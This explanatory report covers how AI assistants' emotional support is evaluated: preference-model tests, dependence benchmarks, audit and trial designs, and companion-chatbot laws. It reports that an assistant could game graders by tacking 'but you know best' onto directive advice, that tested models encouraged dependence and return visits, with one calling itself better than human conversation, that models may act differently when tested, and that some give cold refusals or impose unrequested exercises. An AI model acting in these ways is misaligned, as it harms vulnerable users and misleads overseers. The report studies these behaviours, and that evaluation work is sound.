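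To test whether training would reward disempowering replies, the researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw them out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 replies to each. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies then selected the highest-scoring reply from samples of increasing size. The share of disempowering replies among those selected would rise with sample size if the model favoured them and fall if it disfavoured them, but it hardly changed. Training with that preference model would probably neither cause disempowering replies to these prompts nor prevent them.

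The test also showed how an assistant could game the measure. The model that graded the replies sometimes gave different verdicts on the same advice because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". An assistant trained on those grades could learn to tell the woman exactly what to do and then add that the choice was hers.

### Benchmarks for support and dependence

Transcript studies examine an assistant after people have used it, while benchmarks test it beforehand, usually with another model playing the user. Benchmark designers disagree about what good support is. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (2025) tests models in 100 supportive conversations and scores them by the simulated user's emotions, which makes it a benchmark for the distress aim. The emotion scores correlated at 0.82 with ratings of the simulated user's thoughts, but both come from the simulation, so the correlation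 is not evidence that a real person would feel better. *EmoHarbor* (2026) also favours judging support by the user's own emotional experience.

Other benchmarks test for behaviour that might encourage dependence. *INTIMA* (2025) found that every model tested commonly reinforced companionship, and that models did less to maintain boundaries as users became more vulnerable. *CompanionBench* (2026) gives its lowest mark on boundaries both for fostering dependence and for cold refusals, such as telling the user to consult a professional. It also marks down assistants that impose therapy techniques or homework, so the CBT exercise for the wedding could lose marks unless the woman had agreed to it. *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (Zhou, Guan and Zhang, 2026) gave 32 models a questionnaire about anxiety and avoidance in close relationships. The answers describe a model's manner but do not show how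 it affects the user.

The broadest test is *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), which combined 26 benchmarks into 809 measures and tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations of up to six turns. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for one, but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the rest. On measures of emotional dependence, the figures were 62.8% and 35.0%.

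The models did worst at avoiding messages that might invite the user to continue or come back. They avoided such messages in only 1 of 60 conversations (1.7%), across three scenarios, two age groups and ten models. If the judge counted ordinary remarks like "let me know how it goes", the figure is weaker evidence of manipulation than it looks.

In one exchange that resembles the wedding case, a simulated user felt unheard by a sister. Gemini 3.7 Flash at first said its replies were different from human understanding, but when the user pushed the comparison further, it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation". A benchmark that scored only the user's relief might reward that answer.

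These percentages do not describe ordinary use, because Archiwaranguprok and colleagues instructed the simulated users to push for failures. Their reviewers judged that 71% of the sampled conversations put significant or extreme pressure on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna judged every conversation and was also one of the ten models tested, ranking second behind another GPT-5.6 model. This does not prove bias, but a model from another company should repeat the judging.

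Using human judges would still leave uncertainty. *ESC-Judge* (2025) notes that human ratings of emotional support are expensive and agree only moderately. In the ImpactBench review, most experts agreed with the automated judge in 83% of cases. But on four measures that several experts rated, pairs of experts agreed only 44% to 73% of the time. Random pass-or-fail ratings would agree about half the time.

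### An audit with simulated users

A university auditing how an assistant handles family quarrels could combine simulated users, real transcripts and a randomised trial, since each makes up for a weakness in the others.

The auditors could write 40 simulated quarrels, each in two versions that open with the same message. In one version of the wedding quarrel, the woman wants her brother back in her life, and in the other, she has decided to stop putting up with his contempt. The auditors give this information to the model playing her but not to the assistant, which has to find it out. An assistant that urges both women to attend the wedding, or tells both they needn't, fails the values test. Because the auditors wrote the user's values, they can compare them with the plan she ends up with, which they can rarely do with a real transcript.

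Auditors could test the distress aim by having the simulated woman ask for the same reassurance on five successive nights. They would check whether the assistant helps her tolerate the doubt or reassures her again.

Running each of the 80 versions five times gives 400 conversations. If the results were independent and the assistant passed 80% of them, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 400), or about 4 percentage points. But five runs of one story will often turn out alike. If results within a story have a correlation of 0.5, the 400 conversations are equivalent to about 133 independent ones, and the margin grows to nearly 7 points. Auditors would therefore reduce the margin more by writing new quarrels than by rerunning the ones they have.

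Testing longer conversations is also worth the extra effort. In Anthropic's own tests on suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86% of simulated conversations with several turns. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which limits simulations of any length. An assistant might give the simulated woman more careful advice than it would give a real one.

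### An audit of real transcripts

Real conversations avoid that problem, but serious cases are rare. If the rate in *Who's in Charge?* is right, 10,000 randomly chosen chats would contain about 8 with severe potential to distort beliefs. A classifier with 99% specificity would wrongly flag 1% of the other chats, or about 100. Even if it caught all 8 severe cases, they would make up only about 7% of the flagged chats, so people would have to read those chats before anyone drew conclusions.

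The same arithmetic applies to the published rate. The researchers' classifier rated 0.076% of chats as severe in this way, so it wrongly flagged at most that share, and its specificity must have been at least 99.92%. But if its specificity was exactly that, all the flagged chats could have been harmless. The rate could also leave out true cases, since the first screening step lost about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

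Checking for missed cases takes a lot of reading. If auditors read 300 chats that the classifier cleared and find no severe case, they can be 95% confident only that the rate among cleared chats is below about 1% (3 ÷ 300). At that rate, 10,000 cleared chats could still include up to about 100 severe cases.

Sampling where problems are common would be more efficient. Among 10,000 chats about relationships and lifestyle, about 800 would have moderate or severe potential for distortion. A classifier with 99% specificity would wrongly flag 92 of the other 9,200, so if it found all 800, about 90% of its flags would be correct.

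Auditors also need whole conversations. Nguyen and colleagues found signs of overreliance in most of the companion-app conversations they read, but in only 9.8% of the messages that users wrote. Openly available models detected 12 of the study's 14 kinds of overreliance satisfactorily in at least one set-up, so auditors could search donated conversations without sending them to another company. A single conversation still won't show what the user did afterwards, such as whether the woman went to the wedding.

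### A randomised trial with delayed outcomes

To learn what happened to people afterwards, the auditors could recruit adults who face a difficult family decision in the coming month. They would randomly assign each person to an assistant that aims to reduce distress, one that aims to help people act on their values, one that offers brief kindness and a referral, or no assistant. Everyone would record their distress on the first night and write down any step they had chosen. A week after the event, they would report whether they took it. They would complete the symptom questionnaires and the Valuing Questionnaire at one and three months, and at three months they would also say whether they still endorsed their choice.

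The people with an assistant would then go without it for two weeks, to test for dependence. The 20-item questionnaire by Chen and colleagues could measure how attached participants had become to the assistant.

The number of people depends on how small a difference the auditors want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* standard deviations, with a 5% two-sided test, each group needs about

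n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 15.68 ÷ d²

Adjusting for people's scores at the start removes some of the variation between them, so the trial needs fewer participants. If starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.6, it needs 1 − 0.6², or 64%, of the original sample. Dropout increases the number of people the trial has to recruit.

| True difference | People per group | With adjustment for starting scores | With adjustment and 30% dropout |
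|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 standard deviations | 392 | 251 | 359 |
| 0.06 standard deviations | 4,356 | 2,788 | 3,983 |

A difference of 0.20 would be about 1 point on the PHQ-9 if scores varied as much as they did in the Kai trial. The difference of 0.06 is the one Kirk and colleagues found between emotional and political conversations. With four groups, the trial would need about 1,400 people to detect a difference of 0.20 and 16,000 to detect one of 0.06. A university could run the 1,400-person trial with a reasonable grant. Only a developer could easily run the 16,000-person trial, and a difference of 0.06 matters mainly to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

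The follow-up on chosen steps needs a similar number of participants. If 50% of one group and 60% of another take the step they chose, the trial needs about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The auditors should name one main outcome for each aim before the trial begins, or the developer could later publicise whichever looked better. Testing two outcomes increases the risk of a false positive. Halving the significance threshold for each to 2.5% corrects for this, but raises the number of participants needed to detect a difference of 0.20 from 392 to about 475 per group, before any adjustment.

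The auditors would also have to keep clinicians on call and exclude people in immediate danger, so the results would not apply to the users at greatest risk. If a developer later trained an assistant on the auditors' quarrels or questionnaires, a good score would partly reflect that training, so the auditors should write new quarrels for each audit and keep them private.

### What laws on companion chatbots require

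Legislators have mostly asked companies to record how they respond to crises, which covers only a small part of either aim. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to publish a protocol for handling users' suicidal thoughts. As signed, it also requires them, from July 2027, to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The law defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, so it may cover some general-purpose assistants.

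A count of referrals is hard to interpret. A high number could mean that an operator detects distress well, that many of its users are distressed, or that its software shows a helpline number to users who aren't in crisis. The count would be more useful alongside the number of users and an estimate of how many crises the software missed.

On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed Senate Bill 1119, known as Adam's Law, which substantially expands California's protections for children. Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). They will also have to assess risks to children before they release new products (Brinsa, 2026, *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable*). Simulated users could supply evidence for this assessment, though a trial that measures delayed outcomes would take months. The bills Newsom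 signed that day also limit the length of chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*), but this would do little about brief nightly requests for reassurance.

New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. They must also remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a human. An inspector can check whether the reminder appears, but this does not show whether the conversation helped.

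In December 2025, China's internet regulator published for comment draft rules on human-like AI services that would require providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and to intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction. Providers would also have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users would need a safety assessment. To comply, a provider would have to distinguish dependence from frequent use, which would require monitoring users' feelings closely.
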